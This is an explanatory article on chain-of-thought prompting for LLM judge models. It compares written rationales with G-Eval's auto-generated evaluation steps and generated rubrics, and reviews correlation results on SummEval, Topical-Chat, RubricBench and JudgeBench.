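# Chain-of-thought prompting for judge models: written rationales and auto-generated evaluation steps

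## What is a judge model, and what does it mean to make it reason?

A judge model is a large language model (LLM) that scores a text or chooses between texts. Developers use judges for work they once paid people to do: comparing chatbots, grading summaries, and ranking answers to questions that have no single correct answer. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave the practice its common name, "LLM-as-a-judge", in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wanted an alternative to human evaluation, which is slow and expensive, and to older automatic metrics, which measure how much an answer overlaps with a reference answer and don't work on open-ended questions. Many judges are general-purpose chat models with a suitable prompt. Developers train others specifically for judging, and *FairJudge* (2026) lists JudgeLM, PandaLM and Prometheus among them.

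A judge model can return only a verdict (a score, a label or a preference), or it can reason as well. Making a judge reason can mean two different things, and researchers call both "chain of thought". In one, the judge writes a rationale, which gives its reasons for a particular verdict. In the other, the prompt contains evaluation steps, a numbered procedure that a model wrote beforehand from the criteria and that stays the same for every text. Whether either method improves the verdicts is partly an empirical question about scores. A separate and harder question is whether the written reasons tell a person why the judge decided as it did.

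### What goes in and what comes out

Here is an invented article, with a summary that a judge has to rate for coherence:

> Article: Harwick's council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Street bridge for six months. Engineers had found cracks in two of its supports in March. Buses will take a detour past the station. Shop owners on Mill Street fear a loss of trade and have asked the council for compensation.
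>
> Summary: Shop owners want compensation. Engineers found cracks in two supports in March. Buses will take a detour. The council is closing the Mill Street bridge for six months.

Every statement in the summary matches the article, but the sentences are badly ordered and disconnected. The reader learns about compensation, cracks and buses before learning that a bridge is closing. A human rater might give the summary 2 out of 5 for coherence and full marks for factual consistency.

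Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, divide a judge prompt into four parts: a description of the task, a definition of the quality to rate and its criteria, the text to be rated, and a closing sentence that asks for the rating. This closing sentence, the output instruction, determines whether the judge may write anything besides a number, and much of the research on reasoning judges consists of changing it. The output is the verdict, with or without a rationale. Since a model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, Chiang and Lee normally sample 20 outputs and average the scores.

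The bridge example is pointwise judging, in which the judge scores a single text. In pairwise judging, the prompt contains two texts and the judge picks the better one or calls a tie. Zheng and colleagues published default prompts for both forms, and each prompt asks for a short explanation before the verdict. Other pairwise judges are asked for less reasoning or more. *JudgeBench* (2024) compares a "vanilla" judge, which names the better response without having to explain its choice, with the Arena-Hard judge, which writes its own answer to the question and then analyses both responses before deciding.

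In pairwise judging, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so ten chatbots make 45 pairings per question and a hundred make 4,950. Pointwise scoring avoids this, but it can miss small differences between two good answers, and Zheng and colleagues expect absolute scores to shift more than preferences do when the judge model changes. Pairwise verdicts can also depend on the order of the answers. When Zheng and colleagues gave judges two very similar answers and then swapped them, GPT-4 reached the same verdict both times in 65.0% of cases and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. To address this, they ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won twice. Researchers can also turn pointwise scores into preferences by letting the higher score win.

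### How researchers test a judge

For scores, the usual test is correlation with human ratings of the same texts. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. Spearman's correlation does the same with ranks instead of scores. Kendall's correlation compares the number of pairs of texts that the judge and humans put in the same order with the number they put in opposite orders.

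The Spearman, Kendall and Pearson correlations all run from −1 to 1, and none of them falls if a judge scores every text one point too high. Suppose humans give three summaries 1, 2 and 5, and a judge that avoids extreme scores gives them 2, 3 and 4. Spearman and Kendall are both 1, and Pearson is about 0.96. So a high correlation means that the judge orders texts much as people do, but its scores may still differ from theirs.

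*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) reports that ROUGE-1, a metric based on word overlap with a reference summary, had an average Spearman correlation of 0.192 with human ratings of news summaries. UniEval, the best of the earlier trained evaluators in the paper's comparison, reached 0.474.

Correlations from different papers are often not comparable, because there is more than one way to compute them. A researcher can pool all the texts and compute a single correlation, or compute one for each source document and average those. Chiang and Lee did both for a judge that rated whether dialogue responses used a given fact. From the same scores, they got a Pearson correlation of 0.311 with pooling and 0.685 with averaging.

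For preferences, the usual measure is accuracy, the share of labelled pairs in which the judge picks the text labelled as better. Random guessing scores 50%. What counts as a good score depends on what the labels record. If they record human preferences, even a good judge would be expected to score below 100%, because people disagree with one another. Zheng and colleagues found that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with expert raters 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. (With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%, and chance was 33%.) If the labels record which answer is correct, a perfect judge would score 100%.

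Five datasets supply most of the evidence on reasoning judges:

| Dataset | What it holds | What a judge has to match |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 100 news articles with 16 machine-written summaries each | Ratings from 1 to 5 by three crowd workers and two experts, for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance |
| Topical-Chat | 60 dialogues with six possible responses each | Human ratings for naturalness, coherence, engagingness and groundedness |
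| MT-Bench | 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from writing to maths | About 3,000 votes between chatbot answers, mostly by graduate students |
| RewardBench | Prompts with one better and one worse response, covering chat, safety and reasoning | The label on each pair |
| JudgeBench | Pairs of responses to hard questions in knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding | Which response is objectively correct |

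The first two test the judge's graded opinions about quality, while JudgeBench tests whether it can tell a right answer from a wrong one. These are different skills, so reasoning may not affect them equally.

### Where chain-of-thought prompting came from

The technique began with word problems. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put a few worked examples into the prompt, each with its intermediate steps written out. In one example, a man has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The worked solution is that the two cans hold 6 balls and 5 + 6 = 11, so the answer is 11. Given such examples, a large enough model also wrote out steps for new problems and got many more of them right. Models well below about 100 billion parameters gained nothing, because they wrote fluent steps that made no sense. Even large models gained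 very little or did worse on problems that needed only one step.

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, then showed that the worked examples were optional. They added "Let's think step by step" to the question, let the model write its reasoning, and included that reasoning in a second prompt that asked for the final answer. This method is called zero-shot because the prompt contains no examples. With a 2022 version of GPT-3, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%.

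The figures are of historical interest by now, and developers have since trained models to reason at length before they answer (a "thinking mode"). But the pattern relevant to judges is that step-by-step writing helped where a problem had intermediate results to work out. Checking a maths answer fits that description much more obviously than rating the bridge summary for coherence, so the early successes are weak grounds for expecting a better score there.

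### Why the order of writing matters

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, using only the prompt and the text it has written so far.

Under an explain-then-score prompt, a sentence about the shop owners' demand coming too early is already in the text when the judge produces its score, so it can affect that score. Under a score-then-explain prompt, the judge writes "2" before giving any reasons, so the reasons can't affect the score but can be affected by it. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) makes this point against evaluation templates that ask for the conclusion first, and proposes collecting the evidence before the score. Wei and colleagues had earlier found that when the reasoning came after the answer on word problems, their models did about as well as with no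 reasoning at all.

The argument has two limits. Asking for an explanation might change the score even when the explanation comes after it, because the request is in the prompt, which comes before the score. An explanation that comes before the score can influence it but isn't guaranteed to, since the judge might in effect settle on a 2 while it processes the summary and then write reasons that lead there.

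### Two meanings of "auto-CoT"

CoT is short for chain of thought, and "auto-CoT" is the name of two unrelated methods.

The older one comes from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models*. They wanted worked examples like those of Wei and colleagues without writing them by hand. Their method groups a dataset's questions by similarity, picks a representative question from each cluster, and prompts the model with "Let's think step by step" to write out the reasoning. These examples then go into the prompt for new questions. The method draws from different clusters because the model's mistakes are concentrated in some clusters. On MultiArith, the model got 21.3% of all questions wrong but 52.3% of those in the worst cluster, so a set of near-identical examples could easily repeat one error several times.

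Liu and colleagues use the name auto-CoT differently. In G-Eval, their judging method, a model reads the task and the criteria and writes a list of evaluation steps, which is then included in every judging prompt. The list contains no worked examples or reasoning about a particular text. *Towards the Holographic Characteristic of LLMs for Efficient Short-text Generation* (2026), which uses G-Eval to rate dialogue responses, describes the steps as "intermediate instructions", a better name than chain of thought. From here on, auto-CoT means generated evaluation steps.

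### One summary, three prompts

The three prompts below share a task description ("Rate this summary of a news article"), a criterion ("Coherence, 1 to 5: the sentences should build on one another in a sensible order") and the two texts about the bridge. The replies are invented.

| Prompt | What it adds to the shared parts | What the judge might return |
|---|---|---|
| Score-only | Last line: "Coherence (score only):" | 2 |
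| Score-only with generated steps | Before the texts: "1. Find the article's main point. 2. Check whether the summary presents the points in a logical order. 3. Give a score from 1 to 5." Same last line | 2 |
| Explain-then-score | Last line: "Analyse the summary's coherence, then give a score from 1 to 5." | "The summary mentions compensation before the reader knows that a bridge is closing, and its sentences don't connect. Score: 2" |

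Generated steps show a person what procedure the judge was supposed to follow, but not how it assessed the summary being judged, or whether it followed the procedure at all. A rationale is about that specific summary, but the judge has to write extra text for every case, whereas a model writes the steps only once. A developer can use both in the same prompt.

### Faithful and plausible rationales

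A rationale is faithful if it reports what actually determined the verdict, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing. The rationale in the last row of the table attributes the score of 2 to the order of the sentences. If the score rises to 4 when someone rearranges the summary so that the bridge comes first, then order did matter to the verdict, and the rationale looks faithful. But if the score stays at 2 in any order because this judge marks down every summary under 40 words, then the rationale is unfaithful, even though it is just as plausible.

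A rationale can also be faithful without being plausible. If the second judge had written "2, because the summary is short", it would have faithfully reported a bad reason. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) observes that language models in general can give a wrong answer with an honest account of how they reached it, or a persuasive account that leaves out what influenced the answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) adds that developers want explanations that users like, and that work on making explanations more plausible may make them less faithful.

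Zheng and colleagues count explanations among the advantages of judge models because they make the verdicts "interpretable", but one of their own examples gives reason for caution. They asked GPT-4 to compare two answers about business etiquette in Japan and instructed it to ignore their order. GPT-4 chose the answer shown first as more detailed and better organised, citing its advice on dress and language. When they swapped the answers, GPT-4 chose the other one, again as more detailed, this time citing its points about titles and eye contact. Either rationale would satisfy a reader who saw it alone, but neither mentions the order of the answers, which was the only thing that had changed.

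## How do auto-generated evaluation steps work?

In G-Eval, Liu and colleagues had a model write the evaluation steps because writing detailed instructions by hand for every new task is slow.

### Writing the steps

A person still writes the start of the prompt, which consists of a task introduction followed by a criterion. For summaries, the introduction instructs the model to rate one summary of a news article on one metric. The criterion for coherence, rated from 1 to 5, is that the summary should build from sentence to sentence instead of being "a heap of related information".

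Liu and colleagues then add the line "Evaluation Steps:" and let the model continue. For coherence, it wrote three steps, which in shortened form are:

1. Read the article and identify its main topic and key points.
2. Compare the summary with the article, and check whether it covers the topic and key points in a clear and logical order.
3. Give a score from 1 to 5, based on the criteria.

The prompt contains no article or summary when the model generates the steps, so the model can only spell out the criterion or add to it. In step 2 it did both, repeating the requirement for a logical order and adding a check that the summary covers the key points. The coherence criterion doesn't mention coverage, which is closer to relevance, a quality that SummEval rates separately. A judge that followed step 2 closely might mark down a well-ordered summary for leaving something out.

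The same list of steps then goes into every coherence prompt. SummEval has 1,600 summaries, each rated on four qualities, so four lists cover 6,400 judgements. A bad step can therefore distort every score for the quality it covers, not just the one verdict that a bad rationale can distort.

### Instructions, not a rationale

The full judging prompt contains the task introduction, the criterion, the steps, the article and the summary, in that order. It ends with a form marked "scores ONLY" and the word "Coherence:", after which the judge fills in a number.

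The judge does no written reasoning about the individual case. The steps include reading, comparing and checking, but the judge has nowhere to write down the results. If it does compare the summary with the article, it does so in the computation that produces the score. The steps can't explain why one summary scored 2 and another scored 5, because the judge was given the same steps for both. Liu and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the steps can help explain the results as well as the evaluation process.

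In another of the paper's prompts, for rating how engaging a dialogue response is, the third model-written step begins "Provide a brief explanation for your rating", but the form below it is still marked "scores ONLY". Liu and colleagues seem to have kept the steps as the model wrote them.

### Turning probabilities into a score

Liu and colleagues noticed two problems with using the judge's score directly. On some tasks, one digit dominated (often 3 on a five-point scale), so the scores varied little and correlated poorly with human ratings. The models also usually gave whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, which produced many ties between texts that weren't equally good.

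Their remedy uses the probability that the judge assigns to each possible score, instead of just the score it returns. They multiply each score *s* by its probability *p(s)* and add up the results:

score = Σ p(s) · s

Suppose a judge scoring a summary assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1 to the scores 2, 3, 4 and 5. The most likely score is 4, but the weighted score is 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.6. For another summary, the judge assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 to the scores 3, 4 and 5. The most likely score is again 4, but the weighted score is 4.2. Weighting separates the two summaries, which would tie if the judge returned only its most likely score.

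These probabilities were available for GPT-3.5 but not, at the time, for GPT-4. Liu and colleagues therefore sampled 20 GPT-4 outputs per prompt at temperature 1, where the model draws each output in proportion to its probability, and used the frequencies of the scores as estimates. If the outputs are two 2s, six 3s, ten 4s and two 5s, the average is again 3.6. The estimate is noisy, because with the probabilities in the first example a single output has a standard deviation of 0.8, so the average of 20 has a standard error of about 0.18. That is usually small enough to tell 3.6 from 4.2, but not from 3.7.

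The weighting also adds little unless the judge spreads its probability over several scores, which it may not do if it reasons before scoring.

### How much the steps contributed

To see which parts of G-Eval mattered, Liu and colleagues removed them and measured the correlation with human ratings on SummEval again. With GPT-4 as the judge, they reported these averages over the four qualities:

| Version of G-Eval | Mean Spearman correlation |
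|---|---|
| Full method | 0.514 |
| Without probability weighting | 0.502 |
| Without the generated steps | 0.500 |
| Without the description (task introduction, criteria and steps) | 0.479 |

The steps added only 0.014, while using GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5 added 0.113, about eight times as much. The gain from the steps ranged from 0.009 for relevance to 0.023 for fluency. The table has no confidence intervals, and the comparison doesn't show how much the result would change if the model wrote a different list of steps. Chiang and Lee's re-test later in 2023 also cast doubt on whether the steps reliably help.

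The paper reports average correlations of 0.514 with the steps and 0.500 without them, but its separate correlations for the four qualities average about 0.536 and 0.520. With these recalculated averages, the gain from the steps is still only 0.016, but the loss from also removing the introduction and criteria grows from 0.021 to 0.055. The human-written introduction and criteria may therefore have mattered more than the reported averages suggest.

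The probability weighting raised the mean Spearman correlation by 0.012 but lowered the mean Kendall correlation from 0.446 to 0.418. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to ties, which their version of Kendall's correlation counts as neither right nor wrong. A judge that gives two similar summaries the same whole-number score avoids the risk of ordering them wrongly.

All these scores come from 2023 models, so they are out of date. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, ran the published G-Eval prompts on SummEval with five recent judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, but without the probability weighting. The judges' averaged scores had a Kendall correlation of 0.506 with expert ratings, compared with 0.501 when the benchmark's own annotation guideline replaced the G-Eval prompts. On Topical-Chat, they had Claude Opus 5.5 write new steps, and the Spearman correlation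 was 0.728, compared with 0.730 with the guideline. The two kinds of prompt differ in more than the steps, so this isn't a clean test of the steps, but the results give no sign that current judges need them.

Researchers continue to use G-Eval, often in a modified form. *STELLAR-E* (2026), a pipeline for generating and evaluating test data, uses a scale of 1 to 10, a separate evaluation for each criterion and a temperature of 0. At temperature 0 a model almost always returns its most likely output, so scores are more repeatable, but repeated sampling can no longer estimate the probability of each score. The G-Eval prompt in *Towards the Holographic Characteristic of LLMs for Efficient Short-text Generation* has three steps: read the task definition and criteria, read the dialogue and response, and assign a score. These steps would fit any quality and any dialogue, so they give the judge no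 additional information.

### From steps to rubrics and checklists

In later work, models write a rubric or checklist for each question, usually with items a judge can answer with yes or no. G-Eval's coherence steps are the same for every article, but a rubric for a question about Mount Everest can include an item on whether the response gives its height as 8,849 metres. This example comes from *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025). Such an item gives the judge much more guidance than "read the summary", as long as the model that wrote it got the height right.

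Judging has also changed. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which the judge assesses each criterion in a separate call, writing a critique followed by "true" or "false". A program then adds up the weights of the satisfied criteria and divides by the total of the positive weights. If three criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1, and a response satisfies the first and last, it scores 4/6, or about 0.67. Unlike in G-Eval, the judge writes a rationale about the specific response for each criterion, but the criteria are still instructions written before the judge sees that response.

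Toolkits such as *AutoChecklist* (2026) now combine checklist generation and scoring. Developers also use rubric scores as rewards when they train models on open-ended tasks, so a faulty rubric can both mis-score finished answers and train a model to produce bad ones.

### What generated rubrics add

A judge benefits from having some criteria. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that removing them lowered the correlation with human ratings for both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and lowered it more than removing the reference answer did. But more detail didn't always help, since the correlation was highest when the prompt described only scores 1 and 5 and not the scores in between.

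Furuhashi and colleagues tested whether generated checklists help judge models. GPT-4o wrote the checklists in six ways, for instance with more items, with more specific items, or with a round of self-criticism, and eight judge models used them. Without a checklist, each judge wrote its reasons before the verdict, so the comparison is between a checklist and a rationale. Furuhashi and colleagues also tried using checklists only where a judge's repeated verdicts disagreed.

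Using checklists selectively made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist type in pairwise judging, but in none in pointwise scoring. In pairwise judging, using no checklist was the worst option for six of the eight judges. None of the six ways of writing checklists was best throughout. Furuhashi and colleagues found that many checklist items that didn't improve agreement with human ratings overlapped with items people had written, so the human ratings may be inconsistent.

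Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, compared generated rubrics with human-written ones. Their benchmark has 1,147 pairs of responses, and annotators wrote a rubric for each pair from the instruction alone, without seeing the responses. Seven judges then chose the better response with no rubric, with a rubric they wrote themselves, and with the human rubric. These are the accuracies of four of them:

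| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

DeepSeek gained 19 points from its own rubrics, but the other six judges gained 1.6 to 6.5. Some of these gains may not be due to the rubrics, because without rubrics the judges gave a verdict with no written reasoning, and with them they checked the responses against a list. The human rubrics added another 22 to 28 points.

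That gap is probably larger than it would be on ordinary pairs. The benchmark favours pairs in which the worse response is longer, better formatted or more confident, and pairs on which model judges had reasoned badly. This also explains how a judge without a rubric can score below 50%. But the choice of pairs is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Gemini-3-Flash scored 75.4% with only two randomly chosen items from each human rubric, but 58.0% with a complete rubric it had generated itself. Generating more rubrics didn't help either. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32.

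Generated rubrics can make a judge less accurate. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on 350 pairs of responses from JudgeBench. It chose the correct response in 55.6% of cases without a rubric, but in only 42.9% with rubrics it had written from the question alone. When it also saw sample responses while writing the rubrics, its accuracy rose to 66.8%.

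A plausible reason that a rubric hurt here when it helped on RubricBench is that JudgeBench tests correctness. An item such as "the final value is correct" doesn't help a judge that doesn't know the value, and generic items about clarity apply equally well to right and wrong answers. In Shen and colleagues' set-up, the judge answers each item separately and prefers the response with the higher total, so two responses that satisfy the same items tie. Correctness can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o's accuracy also fell on a set of human preferences from Chatbot Arena, from 67.1% to 55.2%. Even rubrics written with sample responses left it at 64.7%, slightly below where it started.

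### How generated rubrics fail

The most damaging fault is a missing criterion. One user in RubricBench asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year", without giving an interest rate. The human rubric requires the response to notice this and ask for the rate. The generated rubric checks the arithmetic, so the judge rejects a response that asks for the rate and accepts one that assumes 3%. Another user wants Java code that converts queries from SQL, a standard database language, for the MongoDB database "to handle all the cases", which isn't feasible. The human rubric rewards a response that admits this, but the generated one requires a complete solution and specific libraries the user never mentioned. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes similar failures. In one example, a factual error goes unchecked because no criterion covers it. In another, a vague criterion lets an incorrect response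 pass.

Generated rubrics also contain many items that people wouldn't include. Across five methods of generating them, 54% to 76% of the items matched nothing in the human rubric, and the methods recovered only 26% to 54% of the human items. An unmatched item isn't necessarily wrong, since the human annotators kept to essentials. But Zhang and colleagues also rated individual items for necessity and strictness. They put 17.9% of the generated items in the lowest category for necessity, compared with 10.1% of the human ones, and rated 12.8% of the generated items as extremely rigid, compared with 7.7% of the human ones.

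Redundant items cause a less obvious problem because they count one quality several times. For example, a rubric might give an answer one point each for being well organised, having clear headings, being easy to follow, reaching the right result and using a valid method. A polished wrong answer would then beat a plain correct one by three points to two. If the first three items shared one point, the correct answer would win by two points to one.

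Shen and colleagues express this mathematically. They assume that each item favours the better response on average, and show that the probability of a wrong verdict is then at most

exp(−½ · (wᵀμ)² / (wᵀΣw))

Here *w* holds the weights of the items, *μ* how strongly each item favours the better response, and *Σ* how much the items' errors vary, separately and together. The larger the fraction, the lower the limit on errors. If ten equally good items have equal weights and make independent errors, the fraction is ten times as large as for one item. If the errors of each pair of items have a correlation of 0.5 instead, it is only 1.8 times as large, which is less than two independent items would give.

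Their remedy starts with a rubric based on eight sample responses, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Whenever more than two of the eight satisfy an item, a model splits it into narrower items, because a criterion that most responses meet can't separate them. The method discards items that repeat others and items that favour a weak model's response over a strong model's. It stops once it has rejected a set number of proposals (15 in the main experiments). By then, the average rubric has grown from about 7 items to 20. Finally, it adjusts the weights so that items that tend to agree don't dominate the total. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 73.3% on JudgeBench and 73.7% on the human preferences.

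It's not clear how much of the JudgeBench gain comes from better criteria. Accuracy was 62.3% when all the sample responses came from GPT-4o and 72.4% when they all came from Gemini. Shen and colleagues think that GPT-4o benefits from seeing different styles of reasoning. A simpler possibility is that Gemini solved more of the problems and its answers ended up in the rubrics.

*RubricRAG* (2026) retrieves existing rubrics for similar questions and shows them to the model that writes the new one. This gave better results than writing without examples, but across all the methods tested, the correlation with scores from human-written rubrics was only 0.33 to 0.55. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) generates several rubrics, chooses the one that best separates sample responses, adds missing criteria and removes weak ones. It reports scores 9% closer to those from expert-written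 rubrics than the best competing method's, but this measures agreement with the experts' rubrics, not with human verdicts.

Clearer criteria alone may not make a judge agree more with people. Han and Kim had a model rewrite the criteria on which their five judges disagreed most. On SummEval, the judges' agreement with one another then rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, but their agreement with expert ratings did not detectably change. The rewriting model never saw the human ratings, so it could clarify an ambiguous criterion without knowing which meaning the experts intended.

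A good rubric doesn't guarantee a good verdict either, since the judge still has to apply it. Even with the human rubrics, the most accurate judge in RubricBench got 14.7% of pairs wrong. In one case, the rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge wrote that the second response didn't provide one, but chose it anyway for its better explanation. Han and Kim found a similar error with a criterion that forbids asking the user follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged a response consisting entirely of such questions. It correctly wrote that the response should fail, but marked the criterion as met.

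## Do generated steps or written rationales bring scores closer to human ratings?

Liu and colleagues found that generated steps raised G-Eval's average correlation with human ratings by 0.014, but none of the versions they compared let the judge write a rationale. Chiang and Lee's earlier judging method had no generated steps and let the judge answer in any form. Nobody could tell which of these differences mattered, because the two teams had tested their methods on different tasks. Chiang and Lee then tested steps and rationales in a single experiment.

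### Five prompts for one judge

Chiang and Lee used ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo-0613) as the judge because most people could afford it. Few people had access to GPT-4 at the time, and Falcon-40B, then a leading open model, didn't follow the rating instructions well. ChatGPT rated the 1,600 summaries in SummEval and the 360 responses in Topical-Chat on four qualities each. For every rating, they sampled 20 outputs at temperature 1 and averaged the scores.

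The five prompts had the same task description and criteria, but differed in the rest:

- Steps with score-only: the G-Eval arrangement, with generated steps before the text and a form marked "scores ONLY" after it.
- Score-only: the same prompt without the steps.
- Free text: no steps, and a question instead of the form, such as "How coherent is the summary?", followed by the scale. The judge could answer in any form.
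- Score-then-explain: no steps, and an instruction to write the rating first and the reasons on the next line.
- Explain-then-score: no steps, and an instruction to analyse the text "as concise as possible" and then give the rating.

To compare two prompts, they used William's test, which checks whether one prompt's scores correlate with the human ratings significantly better than the other's. The test accounts for the two sets of scores tending to rise and fall together because they cover the same texts.

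These are the results for SummEval. The first four columns are Pearson correlations over all the summaries. The last is the average of the four Kendall correlations, which Chiang and Lee computed article by article.

| Prompt | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Mean Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps with score-only | 0.450 | 0.370 | 0.319 | 0.403 | 0.294 |
| Score-only | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.361 | 0.353 | 0.215 |
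| Free text | 0.460 | 0.476 | 0.477 | 0.324 | 0.294 |
| Score-then-explain | 0.557 | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.509 | 0.358 |
| Explain-then-score | 0.635 | 0.537 | 0.479 | 0.444 | 0.356 |

And these are the Pearson correlations for Topical-Chat:

| Prompt | Naturalness | Coherence | Engagingness | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps with score-only | 0.393 | 0.468 | 0.549 | 0.311 |
| Score-only | 0.408 | 0.443 | 0.557 | 0.358 |
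| Free text | 0.464 | 0.524 | 0.611 | 0.563 |
| Score-then-explain | 0.524 | 0.477 | 0.567 | 0.580 |
| Explain-then-score | 0.573 | 0.486 | 0.628 | 0.725 |

The last row of the Topical-Chat table may be wrong. For the first four prompts, Chiang and Lee got different figures from pooling the responses and from averaging over the dialogues. For explain-then-score, the two methods give the same four figures to three decimal places, so someone probably copied one row into both tables. If the 0.725 for groundedness is the averaged figure, it should be compared with 0.771 for score-then-explain, not 0.580. SummEval is therefore the safer dataset for comparing the two kinds of rationale.

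### What the steps contributed

With score-only output, adding the steps raised the Pearson correlation on SummEval by 0.106 for coherence, 0.050 for relevance and 0.042 for consistency, but lowered it by 0.042 for fluency. All four changes were statistically significant. On Topical-Chat, the steps did not significantly change the correlation for naturalness, coherence or engagingness, and the correlation for groundedness fell from 0.358 to 0.311.

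Chiang and Lee conclude that the generated steps bring no consistent improvement. They don't find this surprising, because the steps often only paraphrase the criteria and instructions. For example, the fluency steps are to read the summary, evaluate its fluency using the criteria, and provide the rating, all of which a judge has to do anyway. The coherence steps add a check on coverage, and coherence is where the steps helped most, but one example isn't enough to establish a connection.

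The conclusion slightly understates the benefit of the steps. By Kendall's correlation, they helped with all four SummEval qualities, including fluency (from 0.177 to 0.203), and on average they helped as much as free text did. The loss on groundedness also becomes a gain when the correlation is averaged over dialogues instead of pooled (0.685 with the steps, 0.666 without). The experiment therefore shows that the effect of the steps varies by quality and can change direction with the choice of statistic, but not that steps harm ratings of fluency or groundedness in general. It also used only one list of steps per quality, and the same model might write a better or worse list on another run.

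Chiang and Lee also combined steps with a rationale, but only in the score-then-explain form and only on Topical-Chat. Adding the steps raised the correlation for naturalness from 0.524 to 0.554, for coherence from 0.477 to 0.512 and for engagingness from 0.567 to 0.613, but lowered it for groundedness from 0.580 to 0.555. They see this as further evidence that the steps aren't particularly useful. With three gains and one loss, the results could equally support using the steps, but the gains are smaller than those from replacing the score-only form with free text.

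### Faults in the G-Eval prompts

While reproducing G-Eval, Chiang and Lee found several problems that make its published results hard to rely on. The released fluency prompt used a scale of 1 to 3, while the human raters had used 1 to 5, and its criteria were very different from theirs. The published GPT-4 results used generated steps for the other three qualities but not for fluency. Even when Chiang and Lee ran the official code on the GPT-4 responses that Liu and colleagues had released, they got different correlations from those in the paper. These problems are further reasons not to read much into an average gain of 0.014.

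Chiang and Lee wrote a new fluency prompt for their own experiment, but they also tried explain-then-score with the mismatched criteria and scale, and the correlation with human ratings dropped significantly. They attribute this to ChatGPT following the stated criteria more closely when it analyses the text first, which moves its scores further from the human ratings if the raters used different criteria. If that is right, the wording of the criteria matters more when the judge writes a rationale, because a bad criterion distorts the scores more when the judge applies it carefully. Chiang and Lee recommend giving the judge the same instructions as the human raters.

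### What the rationales contributed

Both rationale prompts correlated better with human ratings than the G-Eval arrangement did for every quality in both datasets, although some of the differences on Topical-Chat were not significant. The largest gain on SummEval was for coherence, where explain-then-score raised the correlation from 0.450 to 0.635. Chiang and Lee suggest that explanations help more with coherence because it is one of the harder qualities for ChatGPT to rate.

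For coherence, ChatGPT with a rationale correlated more closely with human ratings than GPT-4 without one. Chiang and Lee calculated GPT-4's correlation as 0.581, using the responses that Liu and colleagues had released. GPT-4 did better on the other three qualities, with correlations of 0.575 to 0.600. The comparison is rough because the prompts were different.

Chiang and Lee advise always asking ChatGPT to explain or analyse when it rates, and treating generated steps as optional. They found no significant difference between asking for the explanation before the score and asking for it after. On SummEval, explaining first gives a higher Pearson correlation for three of the four qualities, but scoring first gives a much higher one for relevance, and the mean Kendall correlations are almost identical. They suggest that a developer who can't decide could sample some ratings with each prompt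 and average them.

Chiang and Lee then checked whether this advice depended on the temperature. When they lowered it from 1 to 0.3, the coherence correlation fell from 0.450 to 0.356 for G-Eval, from 0.635 to 0.589 for explain-then-score, and from 0.557 to 0.548 for score-then-explain. They conclude that the rationale prompts are more robust. This is fair for score-then-explain, but explain-then-score also fell from 0.444 to 0.319 on relevance. The runs at lower temperatures averaged five outputs instead of 20, so temperature may not explain the whole change, although they say that results are stable with five or more outputs.

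In a second check, they began the prompt with a persona, either a helpful, honest AI assistant or a careful human evaluator hired for the task. G-Eval's correlation for coherence fell to 0.325 with the assistant persona and 0.308 with the evaluator persona. Explain-then-score stayed much higher, at 0.596 and 0.589. Score-then-explain also reached 0.596 with the assistant persona. Its results with the evaluator persona aren't usable because all four figures are identical to those for a temperature of 0.7, which looks like another copying error.

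These results all come from one model, now more than three years old, tested on two tasks. Chiang and Lee say the findings may not carry over to other datasets and recommend that developers test a judge on their own task.

### How can a later explanation improve a score?

With score-then-explain, the model writes its reasons after the score, so they can't affect it. Chiang and Lee point out that if the output were cut off after the rating, it would look just like a score-only output. Yet on coherence, the correlation with human ratings was 0.557 with this prompt and 0.344 with the score-only prompt, so something in the prompt must cause the difference.

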